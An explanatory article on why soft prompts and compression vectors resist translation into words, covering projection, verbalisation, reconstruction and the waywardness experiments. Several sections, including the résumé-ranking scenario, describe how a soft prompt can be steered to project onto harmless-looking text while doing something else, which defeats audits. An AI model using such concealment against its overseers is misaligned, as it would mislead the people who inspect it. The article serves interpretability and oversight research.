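# Why soft prompts and learned compression tokens resist decoding into words

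## What soft prompts and compression tokens are, and what it means to read one

Soft prompts and compression tokens are vectors (lists of numbers) that a large language model takes as input in place of words. A soft prompt gets the model to do a particular task. A compression token replaces a stretch of text, so the model has fewer positions to process. Both can work well, but neither comes with a translation into words.

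That matters to people who oversee AI systems. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) observes that agents built on language models compact the same memory repeatedly as they work. If that memory is held as learned vectors, an overseer has no text to inspect. A careless translation may be worse than none, because a malicious prompt could hide behind a harmless-looking one, as *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) warned.

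### From tokens to embeddings

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called its vocabulary. The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector learned in training. The embeddings are the rows of a matrix E, which has one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary and d numbers in each row. The embedding of token 500, for example, is row 500. Larger models generally have a larger d. In the Llama series, d ranges from 2,048 in a model with one billion parameters to 16,384 in one with 405 billion.

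After the lookup, the model doesn't use the input tokens again. The layers above receive a grid of numbers with one row per position, and they process each row the same way whether or not it came from E. A programmer can therefore put any d numbers into a row, and the model will process them as it would an embedding. Only V of the possible vectors are token embeddings. The model can also take in all the others, which match no token.

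### Prompt tuning

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, built a training method on this freedom. The usual way to adapt a model to a task was then to adjust all its weights, which leaves the user with a full copy of the model for every task. The cheaper way was to write instructions. To sort film reviews, for instance, one could put "Is the following movie review positive or negative?" in front of each review, an example that Lester and Constant (2022) give in *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts*. Prompt tuning keeps the position of that question and throws away the words. For film reviews it goes like this:

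1. Choose a length p, say 20, and create p vectors of width d. They can start as random numbers, as copies of common tokens' embeddings, or as the embeddings of the answer labels ("positive", "negative").
2. Take a labelled review of n tokens, look up its n embeddings, and put the p vectors in front. The model now has p + n rows of input.
3. Run the model and note the probability it gives to the correct label.
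4. Compute the loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability (the cross-entropy), and work out by backpropagation how each number in the system would have to change to lower it.
5. Apply the change to the p vectors only. The model's weights stay frozen.
6. Repeat with other reviews. Lester and colleagues ran 30,000 such steps, with 32 examples in each.

In symbols, with P for the soft prompt, X for the embedded review, y for its label and θ for the frozen weights, the procedure looks for

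P* = argmin over P of the average, over the labelled data, of −log Pr_θ(y | [P; X]).

Five such vectors for the largest model in the study, an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5, contain 20,480 trainable numbers. With 100 vectors, prompt tuning on that model matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks, but it fell short on smaller models. On SST-2, a standard collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, Khashabi and colleagues got 92.4% accuracy from soft prompts on the much smaller GPT-2 Large.

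The training objective includes a term for predicting the right label, but none for keeping each vector near a word or making neighbouring vectors form a sentence, so any legibility in a soft prompt is a by-product.

### Where the vectors come from

Training on labelled examples produced the film-review prompt, so there is no original text to check a reading against. But when a compressor turns a page of 512 tokens into 128 vectors, we can compare a reading of those vectors with the original page.

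Ge, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model*, trained a compressor of this sort. It compresses the page fourfold into 128 memory slots, which an unmodified Llama model accepts in place of the page. The compute-heavy training happens once, over a large body of text, and each new page then takes one pass through the compressor. Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, similarly compressed instructions by a factor of up to 26 into what they call gist tokens.

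Researchers can also skip the compressor and search directly for the vectors that make a frozen model produce one particular text. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) uses prompt tuning almost unchanged, but replaces the dataset of labelled examples with a single passage. The loss is the model's error in predicting each next token of that passage, given the trained vectors and the tokens before it. Every passage needs its own training run, so the method is impractical for compressing large collections of text. Its purpose is to measure how much a vector can hold when no compressor limits it.

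These origins determine what a reading can be checked against. A compressed page or an optimised passage has a full original text, but a soft prompt does not, so researchers use a substitute. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, say that no known method yields the true description of what a soft prompt encodes. They use the written instructions for the task instead, reasoning that whatever is true of the task should be at least partly true of the prompt.

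The methods also differ in where the stored vectors enter the model. Lester, Ge and Kuratov, with their colleagues, store vectors that enter at the bottom, where embeddings go. Other methods store vectors for every layer. In each layer of a transformer, the design that nearly all these models share, every position produces a key and a value. Later positions compare themselves against the key and take in the value to the extent that they match. Mu and colleagues keep the keys and values computed at their gist tokens. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) directly trains a prefix of activations that reaches every layer. These methods store far more numbers per position, and most of those numbers are not in the space where word embeddings live, so asking which word is closest does not straightforwardly make sense for them.

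### Four kinds of reading

The oldest and cheapest reading is nearest-word projection. For a vector v, compute its distance to every row of E and report the closest token:

word(v) = argmin over tokens t of D(E_t, v).

Studies use different measures of closeness, D. Lester and colleagues used cosine distance, which ignores the vectors' lengths, while Khashabi and colleagues picked the token with the highest dot product, which takes length into account. Lester and colleagues found that the five tokens nearest to a trained vector often had closely related meanings, such as "entirely", "completely", "totally" and "altogether", while those nearest to random vectors did not. The answer labels often appeared among the nearest tokens too, even when training had started from random numbers, so they were not left over from the starting point. But read in order, as a prompt, the words made little sense.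 Khashabi and colleagues later showed that a soft prompt can do one task while its nearest words describe another, a property called waywardness.

Projection is also limited regardless of distance, because it returns exactly one word per vector and treats each vector as if it meant something by itself. Applied to the 128 slots of the compressed page, even a perfect projection would return only 128 words for a text of 512 tokens, so it could not reproduce the page.

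In verbalisation, a language model takes the vectors as input and writes a description of any length, rather than one word per vector. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, used the model that the soft prompt was made for, while Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a copy of the model as a translator. For a film-review prompt, the translator produced "Classify each movie review as 'positive' or 'negative' based on its content", followed by a line about using those exact labels. A verbalisation of the compressed page would be something like a summary.

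In reconstruction, a decoder, often the frozen model itself, has to regenerate the original text from the vectors rather than just summarize it, and the experimenter compares the two texts word by word. This suits the compressed page but has no direct counterpart for the film-review prompt, which has no original text.

Reconstruction scores need careful reading because many rely on teacher forcing. To score the 300th token, the experimenter gives the decoder the vectors and the correct first 299 tokens, even if the decoder would have written something else, and checks only its next guess. Early errors therefore don't affect later guesses. Suppose the decoder gets token 257 of the 512-token page wrong and every other token right. Teacher forcing scores this as 511 out of 512, or 99.8%. The exact-match score that Ge and colleagues use counts only the tokens before the first mistake, which gives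 256 out of 512, or 50%. If the decoder had to continue from its own wrong token, it might or might not get the rest of the page right.

Teacher forcing also makes the vectors seem to hold more information than they do, because a language model can often guess the next word of ordinary prose from the preceding words alone. Kuratov and colleagues subtract the tokens that the model gets right without the vector, and other evaluations should probably do at least this much.

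The remaining kind of reading, questioning, leaves the vectors unchanged and examines what the model does with them. With the compressed page in place, one can ask what year the treaty was signed and check the answer against the original page. The film-review prompt wasn't meant for conversation, so questioning it mostly means supplying reviews, including unusual ones, and checking how the model labels them. Mu and colleagues judged gist tokens by the model's answers, which they compared with those of a model that had no access to the instruction. Without such a comparison, a lucky guess can be mistaken for information stored in the tokens. Questioning is also limited to what someone thinks to ask about.

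### Three tests of a reading

When one of these methods produces a text, we can ask whether the text is true of the vector, whether it leaves anything out, and whether it produces the same behaviour when it replaces the vector in the input.

These all differ from being easy to read. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) call ease of reading scrutability, and call how closely the text matches the vectors faithfulness. They propose to measure scrutability by the probability a language model assigns to the text, and faithfulness by three gaps: the distance between the vectors and the embeddings of their nearest words, the difference in the model's outputs under the two, and the difference in task performance. Nearest-word projections of soft prompts score badly on both scrutability and faithfulness, because the text is gibberish and the performance gain disappears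 when the text replaces the vectors.

The performance gap is the easiest of these to measure, but it can't stand in for the rest, because a true description can fail as a replacement if the model does not do the task well from a description. When Kongsomjit and colleagues used their translator's descriptions as prompts, the descriptions kept about 32% of the soft prompts' performance (0.22 against 0.70, on a measure of word overlap with the correct output). But the original task instructions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks, so the low score does not by itself show that the translations were poor. Ramati and colleagues similarly note that an accurate description from their method does not necessarily get the model to answer with the class labels, as the soft prompt does.

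Text can also produce a behaviour without describing it. Patel and colleagues used an automated search to find prompts for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and one of the results was "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly". With those five words in front, a small GPT-2 model classified 81% of reviews correctly, compared with about half for guessing.

Omissions are harder to detect, at least for soft prompts. The translator's sentence about film reviews is true, but it omits which features of a review determine the decision. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their training data taught the translator only what a task is, not how the prompt solves it. With the compressed page, a reader can compare the reconstruction with the original. Ge and colleagues' model rebuilt "The results prove" as "The experimental evidence proves", which changes the wording but arguably loses nothing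 else.

When there is no original text to compare against, a description can be checked by trying to rebuild the vector from it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe vectors from inside a language model and another to rebuild each vector from its description alone. The language model computed these vectors while processing ordinary text, so they were not soft prompts, but the same check would apply. The rebuilt vectors captured 60 to 80% of the variance in the originals. Either the descriptions omitted the rest or the rebuilding model failed to use it.

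A description can score high here and still be false. Suppose the describing model swapped the words "positive" and "negative", and the rebuilding model learned to swap them back. The vectors would be rebuilt as accurately as before, but a person reading the descriptions would get the sentiment of every review wrong. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves more generally that no reconstruction score can certify what an outside reader will learn from the text.

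In practice, wrong specifics are a bigger problem than swapped words of this kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions tend to get the theme right but the specifics wrong, such as naming a particular king when the text had mentioned only the dynasty. Denamganaï measured the effect of such errors by asking a language-model judge to pick the true account of a conversation from closely matched false ones. On a scale where 0 is the judge's score with shuffled evidence and 100 is a perfect ranking, the judge scored 12 with the descriptions for one model and about 25 with those for another. With the transcript, it scored 92 to 100.

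## The mathematical reason a nearest word says little about a vector

Infinitely many vectors share the same nearest word, so the word alone doesn't identify which one the model received. Those vectors may make the model do quite different things.

### How projection divides the space

There are two common versions of nearest-word projection. With E_t for the embedding of token t, they are

by distance: word(v) = argmin over t of ‖v − E_t‖

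by dot product: word(v) = argmax over t of v · E_t.

The dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. To compare the rules, expand the squared distance:

‖v − E_t‖² = ‖v‖² − 2 v·E_t + ‖E_t‖².

The term ‖v‖² in the squared distance ‖v − E_t‖² is the same for every token, so the closest token is the one with the largest v·E_t − ½‖E_t‖². If all embeddings have the same length, the closest token also has the largest dot product with v. Otherwise, the dot product favours tokens with long embeddings.

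A vector v is closer to token t's embedding E_t than to token u's embedding E_u when v·(E_t − E_u) > ½(‖E_t‖² − ‖E_u‖²). The vectors that satisfy this lie on one side of a flat boundary halfway between the two embeddings. Token t's region consists of the vectors on t's side of its boundary with every other token, and the regions together form a Voronoi diagram. If the token is chosen by dot product instead of distance, the right-hand side becomes zero, so every boundary passes through the origin, the regions are cones, and doubling a vector never changes its word.

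### Three words in two dimensions

Suppose a vocabulary has three words, with the embeddings good = (3, 1), bad = (−3, 1) and film = (0, −2). By distance, the three regions meet at (0, 1), which is exactly 3 away from each word. The region of "good" contains every vector (x, y) with x > 0 and x + y > 1, a wedge that goes on forever. Here are three vectors and their distances to the words:

| Vector | to "good" | to "bad" | to "film" | Nearest word |
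|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = (1, 2) | 2.24 | 4.12 | 4.12 | good |
| b = (10, −3) | 8.06 | 13.60 | 10.05 | good |
| c = (−1, 2) | 4.12 | 2.24 | 4.12 | bad |

Vectors a and b have the same nearest word although they are 10.3 apart, farther apart than any two words in this vocabulary. Vectors a and c are only 2 apart, but their nearest words are opposite.

Suppose that the layers above respond only to the second number. If it is positive, the model classifies film reviews by sentiment, and if it is negative, the model translates them. Then a and b have the same nearest word but make the model do different tasks, while a and c have opposite nearest words but make it do the same task. The example is contrived, but the definition of projection allows it, because projection uses only the embedding matrix and a vector's effect also depends on all the other weights.

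The nearest word also depends on how nearness is measured. The vector (1, −0.5) is closest to "film" by distance but has its largest dot product with "good".

### What the proof covers

In an appendix to their waywardness paper, Khashabi and colleagues prove that infinitely many vectors project to each token. Let r be the distance from a token t's embedding, E_t, to the nearest other embedding. By the triangle inequality, any vector less than r/2 from E_t is more than r/2 from every other embedding, so it projects to t. There are infinitely many such vectors. In the example, the embedding closest to "good" is "film", at a distance of 4.24, so every vector less than 2.12 from "good" projects to it. Vectors a and b are farther away and still project to "good", so the region that projects to "good" is larger than the proof guarantees.

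The proof covers metrics, which are distance measures that obey the triangle inequality and a few other basic rules. The dot product, which Khashabi and colleagues used in their experiments, isn't a metric, and a footnote allows for exceptions of this kind. For example, a fourth word, "fine", at (1, 0) would lie inside the triangle formed by the other three words. Every vector except the origin, where all the words tie, has a larger dot product with one of those three than with "fine", so nothing projects to "fine". Even its own embedding projects to "good", by 3 to 1. But if a token has the largest dot product with some vector, without a tie, it also has the largest with every vector close enough to that one, so infinitely many vectors project to that token under the dot product too.

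A second proposition extends the claim to nearly all possible projection rules, in the sense that a randomly chosen rule sends infinitely many vectors to every token with probability 1. The proof is loose because it never defines the random choice and treats collections of the same cardinality as equally probable. This matters little because the simpler arguments already cover the rules people use.

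Neither proposition covers how the vectors affect the model's output. If a model rounded every input vector to the nearest embedding before its first layer, its regions would be just as large, but all the vectors in a region would have the same effect, and the nearest word would capture that effect exactly. The waywardness hypothesis makes a much stronger claim, that every region, or every combination of regions for a longer prompt, contains a nearly optimal prompt for every task. Khashabi and colleagues trained prompts to project onto chosen texts, and their results support the hypothesis but don't prove it.

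Khashabi and colleagues offer an intuition, based on network depth, for why a region can hold prompts for many tasks however narrow it is. Deeper networks can compute more complicated functions of their input, and a soft prompt enters below the first layer, so every layer acts on it. The layers can therefore turn a small difference between two vectors in the same region into a large one.

Taken literally, "however narrow" is too strong. For inputs of bounded size, a given transformer has a finite Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference between two inputs. If the prompts in a region differ by at most δ, their outputs differ by at most Lδ. Whether a difference of that size is enough to produce a different task depends on the weights and the size of the region, which the depth argument doesn't measure.

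For one real model, counting gives a weaker result than a prompt for every task in every region. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens and got 24,426 different completions. When they varied a single free vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token completions, without exhausting the possibilities. Since there are only 32,000 tokens, thousands of these vectors must share a nearest token with another vector that produces different text.

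### Counting bits

Computers store numbers with finite precision, so in practice each region holds a finite but enormous number of vectors. The Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so identifying one takes log₂(128,256), or about 17 bits. An input vector for the eight-billion-parameter version has 4,096 numbers, which take up 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Projection therefore keeps about one bit in 3,900, and on average about 2^65,519 bit patterns share each word.

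Kuratov and colleagues use the same arithmetic to bound how many tokens a model could generate from one vector. For d numbers of b bits and a vocabulary of V tokens, the bound is

L ≤ d·b / log₂ V,

where L is now a number of tokens. For the vector above it gives about 3,860 tokens. This is an upper bound because it counts every bit pattern as a separate message, whether or not the model responds to the difference, and Kuratov and colleagues found that trained vectors use only a fraction of it.

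Part of the gap comes from differences between vectors that are too small to matter. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) counts only prompts whose outputs differ by more than some tolerance ε. If no vector is longer than r, one vector has at most about (3Lr/ε)^d distinguishable settings, where L is again the Lipschitz constant. Each number then carries at most log₂(3Lr/ε) bits. If 3Lr/ε were 16, that would be 4 bits per number, or 16,384 for the whole vector. In a deep network, L may be so large that the formula allows more than 16 bits per number, in which case the limit adds no information. But the same reasoning also shows that the number of input–output pairs a fixed transformer can reliably memorise from a soft prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length.

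Some differences between prompt vectors have no effect, however large they are. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, study a network with one attention layer and work out the soft prompt that makes it compute a given function. Each prompt vector only has to satisfy a set of linear equations, with two more equations than there are numbers in the query. If the query has 10 numbers and the network's vectors have 100, there are 12 equations in 100 unknowns, so the prompt vector can move freely in 88 dimensions without changing the network's output for any query. Hsu and Lai pick the shortest solution, but the others work equally well, and in a model with a vocabulary they could have many different nearest words. Large language models probably leave much less exact freedom, because many heads and layers use the same vector.

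### What a soft prompt cannot make a model do

Even with all this capacity, a soft prompt doesn't have unlimited control over a frozen model. Petrov and colleagues show why by looking at a single attention head. The shares of attention that a position i gives to the positions it can see add up to 1. Call the resulting mix of their values t_i. Now put a trained vector s in front, and let α_i be the share of attention that position i gives to it. The other shares all shrink by the factor 1 − α_i, and the output becomes

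α_i W_V s + (1 − α_i) t_i,

where W_V is the frozen matrix that turns an input into its value. Suppose a position gave 60% of its attention to "enjoy" and 30% to "movie". If the trained vector takes half of the total, those shares fall to 30% and 15%, and "enjoy" still gets twice as much as "movie". The vector can't reverse that order. It can only push the output towards the fixed vector W_V s, and the text determines how hard it pushes.

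A longer prompt can shift an attention layer's output in more directions. But in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, attention was divided among the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every input, so the prefix acted almost like a single fixed shift. If so, the prefix affects that layer through a weighted sum of its vectors, which is another reason not to translate them one at a time.

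To see what this does to learning, they trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to sort digits in ascending order, and it reached 91% accuracy. Retraining all the weights taught it descending order with 85% accuracy, while training only a prefix gave 0%. A second model had learned four tasks (sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one and adding two) with no signal for which one to do, and it did each about a quarter of the time. A one-vector prefix for any of the tasks raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%. In a deeper model with the same four skills, a prefix could also combine two of them, sorting in ascending order and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But a prefix reached only 1% accuracy on a task the model had never learned, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs.

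These are toy models, and the restriction on attention holds strictly only within one layer. The push from one layer changes the next layer's input, so it can alter attention there. In the first version of their paper, from October 2023, Petrov and colleagues called soft prompts "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning. The 2024 version says "potentially less expressive" and leaves open how far the limits apply to large models.

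Other proofs seem to support the opposite conclusion. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) shows that a suitable transformer can approximate any function in a broad class given the right soft prompt, but also identifies transformers for which prompt tuning fails. Petrov, Torr and Bibi themselves prove in a follow-up, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, that prefixes on a single attention head are enough to approximate any continuous function. Meyer and colleagues object that such proofs use transformers whose weights are chosen for the purpose, and calculate that one construction would need a prompt larger than the number of atoms in the universe to memorise two short examples. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) adds that the proof by Petrov, Torr and Bibi doesn't show that training would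 find the required prefixes.

Hsu and Lai's result is harder to dismiss, because their network's weights are random rather than designed. Each vector in their prompt stores one example, an input with its answer. The network compares the query with the stored inputs and averages the answers, giving more weight to closer matches. With enough examples, this approximates any reasonably smooth function. The result is consistent with the limit on attention, because the query is a single position and all the useful attention goes to the prompt. It shows that a soft prompt can, in principle, carry a table of answers instead of selecting a skill. But the network is far simpler than a language model, and Petrov and colleagues argue that real models, which learn from tokens, don't use prompts as lookup tables.

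### Whether a limited repertoire makes description easier

If soft prompts mostly select skills the model already has, describing one should take fewer bits than the 65,536 in each of its vectors. In the four-task model, two bits are enough to identify which task a prefix selects, and many different vectors would fit the same description. But a prompt that worked like Hsu and Lai's table might have no description much shorter than the table.

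For a large language model, the saving is less certain. Nobody has a list of its skills, some of them may have no everyday name, and a prompt can combine several. Finding words that can replace the prompt, rather than describe it, is even harder. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that finding the best word prompt of practical length is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. They also prove that for some sets of questions, no fixed transformer can produce every possible set of answers from word prompts of practical length. They contrast this with soft prompts, but acknowledge that the positive results for soft prompts come from quite different settings, so the results aren't directly comparable.

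Even when a model can do only a few tasks, the nearest word is still uninformative because it doesn't reflect how the model's weights use the vector. In the four-task model, the activations after the attention layer didn't indicate the task when there was no prefix. Adding a prefix made them form a separate cluster for each task, so a reader could identify the selected task from the activations without looking up any word.

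## Experiments that make a soft prompt project onto any chosen text

To test how far waywardness can go, Khashabi and colleagues picked a text unrelated to the task, then trained a soft prompt both to do the task and to project to that text. This usually worked, and the prompt lost about 2% of its accuracy or less.

### Steering a prompt towards a text

The waywardness hypothesis is that every text has a nearly optimal soft prompt that projects to it. "Nearly optimal" means that the prompt's test loss is within Δ of the loss of the best soft prompt of the same length, L. A large enough Δ would make the hypothesis true of almost any model, so it is only interesting if Δ is small, and the experiments estimate how small Δ is.

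To find such prompts, Khashabi and colleagues added a penalty to the usual prompt-tuning loss:

loss(P) = task loss(P) + γ · ‖P − E(text)‖² / L.

E(text) denotes the embeddings of the chosen text, so the penalty is the average squared distance between each vector and the embedding of its assigned word. The number γ sets the weight of the penalty. At γ = 0 this is ordinary prompt tuning, and at a very large γ the vectors stay on the words and accuracy drops. A value of 0.01 gave a reasonable compromise for every task and text.

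The team used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. Of the 62 target texts, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. For each text and dataset, the team trained one prompt with the penalty and one of the same length without it. Both prompts started from the text's own embeddings and were trained for 2,000 steps. The table shows averages over all the texts and three repetitions.

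| Dataset | Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Relative drop | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Film reviews, positive or negative | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 | Film reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| AGNews | News stories by topic | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subj | Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
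| TREC | Questions by type of answer | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

Word overlap is an F1 score that combines the share of projected words found in the target text with the share of target words found in the projection. At 94%, typically one word is wrong. TREC is the exception, perhaps because good soft prompts for it are hard to train in the first place.

One of the news prompts projected, word for word, to an instruction that begins "Write down the conclusion you can reach by combining" and then mentions two facts. The prompt sorted 89.2% of the stories correctly. A prompt for grading film reviews projected to a line of C++ code that keeps a number within a range, and its accuracy was 50.5%, about the average for prompts without the penalty.

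When a projection didn't match the chosen text, the wrong word sometimes hinted at the task. In one news prompt, "Category" replaced "and". In a film-review prompt, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and accuracy was slightly higher than for the prompt that matched its text exactly (53.6% against 51.2%). But another news prompt contained the stray word "Messi", which would not help a reader much in identifying the task.

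On all five datasets, accuracy fell more when soft prompts were made to project onto instructions for other tasks than onto random sentences. The gap was largest on SST-5, where accuracy fell by 3.3% against 0.7%. This may be because such an instruction pushes the model towards its own task, and the vectors have to counteract that.

### Prompt length, model size and true descriptions

Very short prompts were hard to steer toward a chosen text. On the news task, prompts of four tokens reached less than 60% overlap with their target texts. With seven tokens or more the loss of accuracy was marginal, and with 14 or more the overlap was nearly perfect. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that four vectors don't have enough capacity to both do the task and match the text. The form of the penalty supports this. It averages over the vectors, so moving one vector a given distance from its word raises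 the penalty seven times as much in a four-token prompt as in a 28-token prompt, yet the vectors in the short prompts still moved away from their target words.

Larger models lost less accuracy when their soft prompts were made to project onto a chosen text. On SST-2, with γ chosen so that overlap stayed above 98%, the relative drop in accuracy was 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), between 0.5% and 0.7% for the two middle sizes, and 0.2% for the largest (1.5 billion). This fits the idea that deeper networks can make more use of small differences in their input. But larger GPT-2 models also have wider embeddings, which give each vector more directions to move in, so the experiment can't separate the effects of depth and width. It also covers only one family of models and one easy task.

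If a soft prompt's position reflected its task, it should be easier to find a good prompt near a true description of the task than near irrelevant text. To test this, the team wrote five true definitions for each task and steered prompts towards those instead. The average drop was 1.6%, compared with about 1.4% for the irrelevant texts. With true definitions, the drop was smaller on TREC (0.5% against 2.3%) but larger on Subj (4.1% against 1.5%).

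The control shows that, at least in GPT-2 Large, the area around a true definition is no better a place to look for a good prompt. Khashabi and colleagues take this as further evidence that soft prompts "don't relate to the task being solved", but that conclusion is too broad. GPT-2 Large was trained to continue text, not to follow instructions, so a definition probably gave it little help to begin with. A model trained on instructions might give a different result.

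### The résumé prompt

Khashabi and colleagues also describe how someone could exploit waywardness. Suppose a company sells a soft prompt that ranks résumés and, intentionally or not, disadvantages a minority group. To reassure customers, the company shows them the prompt's nearest words, which describe a fair ranking. Customers who test the prompt on a few résumés will miss the problem if none come from the affected group.

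Nobody trained a discriminatory prompt to test this scenario, but the experiments make it plausible, because the seller controls the training and can add the penalty. The buyer can easily check the projected words by giving them to the model as an ordinary prompt and comparing the resulting ranking with the soft prompt's. If the rankings differ, the words don't explain the soft prompt's behaviour. The comparison won't show what the soft prompt does instead, and it covers only the résumés that the buyer tries.

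Waywardness also makes it harder to find good written prompts. One approach is to train vectors for a task and reward them for projecting to fluent text, in the hope that the text will be a usable instruction. But the resulting vectors can perform the task well and project to fluent text that is irrelevant to it.

### How much the steering proves

In these experiments, training began at the chosen text, and the penalty kept pulling the vectors back towards it. The overlap scores therefore measure how well steering works, not how often a prompt trained without a target text would project to something misleading. Khashabi and colleagues remark only in passing that ordinary soft prompts project to "seemingly irrelevant" words.

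Kongsomjit and colleagues cite the paper as showing that projections are "often misleading", but the steered experiments show only that they can be. In at least one case, unsteered projections worked fairly well. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) studied a model that takes both images and text, and found that replacing each trained vector with its nearest word or image patch kept most of the improvement from training.

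This experiment shows that a dishonest developer can steer a soft prompt to project onto chosen text, which rules out nearest-word projection as an audit of someone else's prompt. Developers who want to understand a prompt they trained themselves need to know how often projection fails without steering, which this experiment doesn't measure.

### The same effect in image models

Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, ran a similar test on three models that connect text with images. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates pictures from a prompt, OWL-v2 finds objects named in a prompt, and a version of CLIP classifies images by comparing them with text. The team trained vectors to represent 40 visual concepts, such as a sombrero or a particular toy duck, using eight images per concept.

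Instead of a penalty, they used a hard limit. Each vector started at the embedding of an anchor word, such as "cat", and had to satisfy

‖v − E_anchor‖ ≤ δ · r,

where r is the distance from the anchor to the nearest other token. After any training step that took the vector outside this ball, the procedure moved it back to the edge. With δ below 0.5, the anchor is certain to remain the nearest word, because this is the same ball that appears in the many-to-one proof. Four values of δ (0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1), ten anchors, 40 concepts and three models gave 4,800 trained embeddings.

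Performance stopped improving at δ = 0.5, so the vectors reached their best performance without leaving the region of a usually unrelated anchor. One vector whose nearest word was "cat" made Stable Diffusion draw a vase. Vectors near "vase" and near "candle" produced almost the same picture of a toy duck. Starting from the concept's own name gave no clear advantage over starting from an unrelated word, which agrees with the GPT-2 control that used true definitions.

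This is stronger than the GPT-2 result in one way, because the limit guarantees which word is nearest, whereas the penalty only encouraged it. But the task was easier, because each vector had to evoke a kind of object, and the model already knew names for most of the objects.

Trabucco and colleagues also looked at where in the model the anchor word loses its influence. They took a vector trained to mean "sombrero" near the word "strawberry" and generated pictures using only the earlier layers of the text encoder. Those pictures showed strawberries, while using all 24 layers produced a sombrero. The nearest word was therefore a fairly good description of what the early layers computed, but the later layers overrode it. This matches the explanation from network depth.

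### Moving a vector to another model

If a trained vector represented its concept the way a word does, it should also work in other models. To test this, Trabucco and colleagues used least squares to fit a linear map between the embedding spaces of each pair of models, based on more than 40,000 words in both models' vocabularies. They then trained vectors for a concept without any limit on distance, mapped them into the other model's embedding space and tested them there.

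The table shows performance after the move as a share of the performance of vectors trained directly for the receiving task. Each figure comes from whichever of the four datasets gave the best transfer.

| Trained for | Moved to generation | Moved to detection | Moved to classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | – | 28% | 59% |
| Detection | 30% | – | 26% |
| Classification | 84% | 28% | – |

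The 84% figure applies to common categories such as trains and cows. When the concept was one particular object, vectors moved from classification to generation lost fine detail.

A poor map could also explain these losses, so the team tested it on the embeddings of ordinary words that they had left out when fitting it. Those worked almost as well in the new model as its own embeddings did. A small neural network, which is a more flexible map, moved the trained vectors slightly less well than the linear map did. Word embeddings with a little random noise added also worked after the move, but this is a weak control because a model that ignores random noise needs only the word itself to transfer. Trabucco and colleagues conclude that the trained displacements resemble adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that exploit the weights of one particular model.

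*Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models* (Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, describes vectors moved between models as snapping to the nearest word that both models know. If so, "strawberry" describes the sombrero vector badly for the model that trained it and fairly well for the others. The paper also tested whether vectors add up, so that one for orange cats is roughly "orange" plus "cat", and found that they didn't for any model or concept.

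*Are All Models Multimodal?* (Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues, 2026) found a related split in what transfers between language models. The researchers replaced the input embeddings of 82,663 tokens in Google's Gemma 3 with linearly mapped embeddings from another model, Qwen3, rescaled to Gemma's usual length. Gemma's accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, fell only from 78.7% to 77.5%, so the word embeddings transferred well. They then trained a layer that turns recorded speech into soft-prompt vectors for one language model, and tried to pass those vectors to a second one.

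Maps fitted on words or text failed. Across 113 configurations, none of 628,167 transcriptions had a word error rate below 50%. A map fitted on the speech vectors themselves worked, with an error rate of 3.2% on clean recordings for the best pair of models. So a linear map could work for these vectors, but word embeddings weren't enough to determine it. The speech vectors were also far from every token, whereas many of the visual vectors were very close to a word, so the two failures may have different causes.

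### Larger language models

The largest model in the GPT-2 experiments has 1.5 billion parameters, and all three image models use CLIP-type text encoders. Two studies of larger chat models found that vectors can change a model's behaviour while their nearest words stay the same. Neither study steered a prompt towards unrelated text, so the evidence for the trend with model size still comes from GPT-2.

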